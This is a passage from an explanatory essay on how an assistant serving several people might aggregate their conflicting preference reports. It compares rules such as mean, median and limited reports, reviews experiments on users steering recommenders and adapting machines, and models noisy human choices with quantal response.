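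The limited-reports rule loses nearly all its advantage over the median rule, and with an error just above 0.1 it would be the worse of the two. But this depends on how the designer labels the reports. The third and fourth rows describe the same rule, but each report moves the dial by its full amount in the third and by half in the fourth. A mistake of 0.1 about the other person's report is therefore a mistake of 0.1 about the dial in the third row and 0.05 in the fourth. Expecting an average of 0.6 is also odd when no report can exceed 2/3. I'd judge the rule by the fourth row, which people used to averages would also find easier to understand.

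People who use the dial repeatedly can correct their expectations. Under the mean or limited-reports rule, each of two people can work out the other's report from the dial and their own report. If both do this long enough to learn the other's average report, and then adjust at the same time, their error shrinks by half under the mean rule and by two thirds under limited reports, changing sign each round. With ten people under the mean rule, it shrinks by only a tenth per round, because everyone overreacts to everyone else. People avoid this overreaction if they adjust one at a time, as in the process Li and colleagues describe.

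People may also be wrong about the rule. If both think the assistant takes the mean when it takes the median, they exaggerate for nothing, and the excess loss rises from 0.0208 to 0.0234. The opposite mistake helps the group, because people who report honestly without realising that the mean rule rewards exaggeration produce no excess loss. If a share q of people exaggerate optimally and the rest are honest, the mean rule has an excess loss of q/48, which is lower than the limited-reports rule's when q is below 4/9. So a designer choosing between these two rules needs to know what share of people will exaggerate.

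### People who try to steer a recommender

The best evidence on how people respond comes from recommendation systems. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analysed data from 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing new. The songs were in fact random throughout, so any difference in behaviour between the groups came from what people believed about the algorithm.

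People who thought that likes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs, while those who thought that listening time mattered rated 6.4. The second group also rated about three fewer songs than people who heard nothing new, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. That makes it less likely that people were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and these people rated 3.6 more songs and skipped more within the first five seconds.

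One result fits the theory less well. The description of the algorithm should have had more effect on people who expected recommendations, since they had more reason to care how it worked, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. The description's effects on listening time were also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although people who expected recommendations spent less time on each song.

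In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they try to steer the algorithms they use in everyday life. That is close to the 4/9 at which the mean and limited-reports rules do equally well, but the comparison is loose, because each participant had their own playlist and these users were mostly trying to help the algorithm learn their tastes. They resemble the person who makes one staple and one paperclip to inform the robot more than the colleague who reports 1 to outweigh somebody else.

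Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States for *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023). About 60 per cent said they act to shape their future feed. Some press "like" on videos they don't enjoy in order to see more of a certain kind. Nearly 30 per cent said they would watch different things in a private mode that the algorithm ignored.

The paper models the platform as a committed planner that shares its users' goals. The platform announces a policy, watches what each user consumes during a trial period, and then recommends content. Users have to know their own tastes, the policy and how their choices become data. They don't need to know what other users like, because the platform knows how tastes are distributed and its policy already reflects that. The paper uses a version of the copying argument to prove that a platform that anticipates users steering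 its recommendations does at least as well as one that takes their behaviour at face value.

Steering can hurt the people who do it even though the platform aims to help them. In one example, users with a minority taste avoid mainstream content they would enjoy, because watching it might get them classified with the majority. The example also has them watch everything made for their group, including pieces they don't like, but that doesn't follow, because the stated policy counts any user who avoids all other content as a minority user.

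Haupt and colleagues admit that real users don't know the policy and act on "folk theories" about it. This is a serious problem for the planner's model, because a rule influences people only through what they believe about it. They suggest that the platform promise to ignore certain content, such as videos that nearly everyone likes. People can act on that promise without understanding the rest of the algorithm. An assistant serving several people could make similar promises, such as to ignore how often someone repeats a request.

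### One person and one adapting machine

In experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, people kept a bar short while a machine adapted. The participants saw only the height of the bar, which showed their own cost. The results suggest that people can reach a best reply with very little knowledge.

In the first experiment, each person played alone against the machine at seven speeds of adaptation, with two trials per speed in random order. At the slowest speed, people's choices differed significantly from the Stackelberg prediction but not from the Nash prediction, and at the fastest speed the reverse was true. With 20 people, the lack of a significant difference is fairly weak support for either prediction, but the shift from Nash to Stackelberg is clear. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) also finds that how fast a machine adapts affects where play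 ends up.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated each person's policy from pairs of trials and then chose its best policy in response. People adapted in turn, and play moved in their favour and against the machine.

Isa (2025), in *An Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum in a Repeated Human-Machine Interaction*, tested a machine closer to an assistant, with 80 people. The person and the machine had the same cost function, but only the person knew it. The machine searched for the lowest cost by trying policies and observing how the person responded. The person didn't need to know anything about the machine for this to work.

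People facing other people can also settle at an equilibrium without formal reasoning. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks. Pairs of people mostly reached Nash outcomes, while a single person playing both sides, one with each hand, reached cooperative outcomes. Assistance games differ in a similar way, since a single coordinator can solve a game with one person but not a game with several.

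The results of all these experiments depend heavily on constant feedback. Someone watching a bar can find the best position by trial and error, but setting an office dial once a day gives a person much less information, and the other person's changing wishes make it harder to interpret. No published experiment seems to have tested several people with conflicting preferences using one adaptive assistant, so how they would set the dial can still only be predicted from theory.

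### Replies with mistakes in them

The experiments suggest that people respond to incentives, but not that they always choose the exact best reply. Quantal response, a model that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones. If $L(r,\theta)$ is the expected loss from report r for a person of type θ, the usual version gives each report the probability

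$$P(r\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{-\lambda L(r,\theta)}}{\sum_{r'}e^{-\lambda L(r',\theta)}}.$$

When λ is 0, people choose at random, and as λ grows they approach the best reply. In a quantal response equilibrium, the expected losses account for everyone else's mistakes. People in this model can therefore choose imperfectly, but they still predict one another correctly on average. *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions* considers related equilibria for physical tasks that people do together.

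Several of the earlier conclusions still hold, including the copying argument. If a committed assistant copies a strategic one's policy, people face the same expected losses, so they make the same choices with the same mistakes. The question of what an assistant should believe after an unexpected report no longer arises, because people now send every report some of the time and Bayes' rule always applies.

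Commitments that rely on a near tie do much worse. In Conitzer's game, the leader earned almost 2.5 by playing Down just over half the time, so the follower barely preferred Right. A noisy follower would choose Right only about half the time, and the leader would get about 1.5. With λ = 10, the leader does best by playing Down 68 per cent of the time and gets 2.27, still far more than the 1 it gets without commitment. Commitment therefore keeps most of its value, but the best rule needs a safety margin.

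At the dial, noise does the most damage to the strategic assistant. Give each person two buttons, "warmer" and "cooler", and suppose that the assistant first reads them as ideal points of 3/4 and 1/4. With λ = 12, someone who wants 0.9 presses the wrong button 8 per cent of the time, and someone who wants 0.6 does so 35 per cent of the time. The average ideal point of those who press "warmer" is then 0.68, so a strategic assistant reads the button as 0.68. Its readings are now closer together, people have less to gain from pressing the right button, and they make more mistakes. When the two readings are a small distance w apart, the average ideal points behind the two buttons are about

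$$\frac{\lambda w}{12}$$

apart. If λ is 12 or less, this gap keeps shrinking until the assistant ignores the buttons. Babbling is then the only equilibrium with two buttons. A committed assistant can stop the process by holding its readings at 3/4 and 1/4.

| Assistant | Excess loss with exact replies | Excess loss with λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic, two buttons | 0.021 (best equilibrium) | 0.083 |
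| Committed to reading two buttons as 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.021 | 0.056 |
| Committed to the mean | 0.021 | 0.060 |
| Committed to limited reports, $r_1+r_2-1/2$ | 0.009 | 0.062 |
| Committed to the median with a vote at 1/2 | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| Dial fixed at 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The last column comes from numerical approximation. The ranking of the rules changes completely when people's choices are noisy. The median rule protects people from the effects of wrong beliefs about others, but it does worst of the four committed rules under noise. A person's report often makes no difference under this rule, because the other report or the fixed vote decides the outcome, so people lose little by reporting carelessly. Limited reports fall from first to third, and two crude buttons with fixed meanings do best.

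These results depend on λ, which nobody has measured for people sharing an assistant. At λ = 12, people make many mistakes. At λ = 48, the strategic assistant with two buttons again has an informative equilibrium, with an excess loss of 0.024, close to the figure for exact replies. The experiments with the bar suggest that people who get constant feedback choose quite precisely. People who tell an office assistant once a morning how warm they want the room may be much less careful, and may not care enough about the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 to think about it.
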